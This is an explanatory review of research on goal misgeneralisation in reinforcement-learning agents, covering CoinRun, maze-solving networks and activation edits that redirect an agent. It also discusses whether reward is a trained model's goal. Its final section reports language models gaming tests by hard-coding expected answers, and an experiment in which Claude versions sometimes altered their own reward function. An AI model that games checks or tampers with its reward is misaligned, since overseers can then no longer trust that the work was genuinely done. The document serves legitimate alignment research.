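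The coin had some effect on the agents' behaviour. To estimate how often the agents would hit a coin by accident, the researchers measured how often the agents would have touched an invisible one. The agents missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones.

Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with a method called ACE learned to pursue the coin without reward information from the test levels, although it continued to learn in those levels. The paper also notes that an agent may collect more coins merely because it gets better at avoiding monsters and lava.

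The other experiments by Langosco and colleagues suggest which substitutes a network tends to learn. In one, agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another, agents received a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests were plentiful in training and keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed this, the agents collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes they also tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

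### Different goals in the policy and the value function

The CoinRun agents had a policy output and a value output, and Langosco and colleagues tested what each had learned. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the predicted value was much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The value output had evidently learned to use the end of the level to predict reward, perhaps by recognising the wall there.

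The researchers then made the wall permeable. The value output was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall. If the policy had pursued a high value output, the agent would have stopped there or come back. Instead it continued right through the wall in all 114 runs that reached it. An observer who had inferred the agent's goal from its value output would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

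The agent's training objective is to collect coins, its value output favours the wall, and its behavioural objective is to move right. None of this requires a learned objective. A network that had learned "go right, and jump when something is in the way" would produce the same results without comparing outcomes. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

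They also tried to measure whether behaviour is directed at a goal. For a path through a small grid, they compared two probabilities. One was the probability of the path if an agent were heading for some square, averaged over all possible squares. The other was its probability under a fixed rule for each square, averaged over all such rules. The method gave a path to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and a path that went nowhere in particular a probability of 0.07. It distinguishes a wrong goal from incompetence, but because it uses only the path, it gives a stored policy that walks to the old location the same score as a search that aims there.

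### Cheese in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. One of these networks, trained with the cheese always somewhere in the 5×5 squares at the top right, has become the best-studied case of goal misgeneralisation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined this network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers.

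They first looked at the agent's choices in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese split from the route to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted from three distances whether it would reach the cheese, with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "yes". The choice therefore depends partly on the layout.

The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the network's choice even after accounting for the number of steps. An agent that compared complete routes would have no reason to use the straight-line distance, because cheese on the other side of a wall may be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it.

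They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. By inspection, they found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they replaced their activations with those from the same channels in another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels thus affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, though they carry other information as well.

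### Moving the target with one number

In an experiment on a maze-solving agent, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation out of 32,768. They chose a square in the maze and set the activation at the corresponding position in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to it. In mazes of 13×13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. With a score of 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour only about 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% with a score of 0.695. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better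 than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

Mini and colleagues also calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference that represented the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it had no effect. If the network stored the strength of each goal as an adjustable number, adding and subtracting should both have changed the agent's behavior in each case.

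"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" describes the 11 channels as representations of a goal. The results support a weaker reading equally well, in which the channels represent where the cheese is and later layers steer the agent there. On that reading, the edit would have made the network represent cheese where there was none, leaving its goal unchanged. Some of the paper's own evidence supports this, since subtracting the difference in activations caused by the cheese often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. Wentworth's proposal would require an edit that made the network seek something other than cheese while it still represented the cheese's location correctly.

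This network comes closer to having a learned objective than the CoinRun agents do, because an internal representation of a target affects its choices. Nobody has shown that it generates and compares routes. The Sokoban network does generate and reject routes, but the criterion it uses to select them at best approximates its reward.

### Language models and reward hacking

Developers report that language models trained by reinforcement learning engage in *reward hacking*. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that contains the expected answers to the tests and doesn't work otherwise. This differs from the behaviour Turner wrote about, though it may look like evidence against him. The model has found an unintended way to pass the tests. A reward optimiser in his sense would also seek the reward when it could get it without passing any, for example by overwriting the program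 that calculates the reward.

In 2024 Anthropic tested something close to this by training versions of its model Claude on a series of tasks designed to lead it step by step towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general drive towards the reward signal in that model, though a rare behaviour can still matter in a system that people use millions of times.

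Turner's original argument is also weaker for language models than for a robot trained from scratch. The robot can't aim at reward early in training because it has no concept of reward. A language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about how to get more reward and the reasoning succeeds, training will strengthen that reasoning. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case, and added in 2025 that such training might well reinforce such thoughts.

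A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether reward is its goal. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" could be referring loosely to doing the task well, imitating text about AI systems, treating reward as a means to something else, or stating a goal that it actually uses. The words would be the same in all four cases, and often the action would be too.

Goal-directed behaviour can develop even without reward. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that a large enough model trained only to predict text may learn to imitate the people who wrote it, who had goals. The model is trained to predict accurately, but it may behave as if it were trying to win an argument or finish a program.

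A better behavioural test would use many different tasks in which the model could either earn reward or succeed at the task, but not both. Consistent choices would establish a behavioural objective. To establish a learned objective, researchers would have to find what the model represents as its aim, change only that, and see whether the model uses the same abilities to pursue the new aim. The maze experiments attempted this by changing a single number on a map, and even there it is uncertain whether the edit changed the goal or only the apparent position of the cheese.
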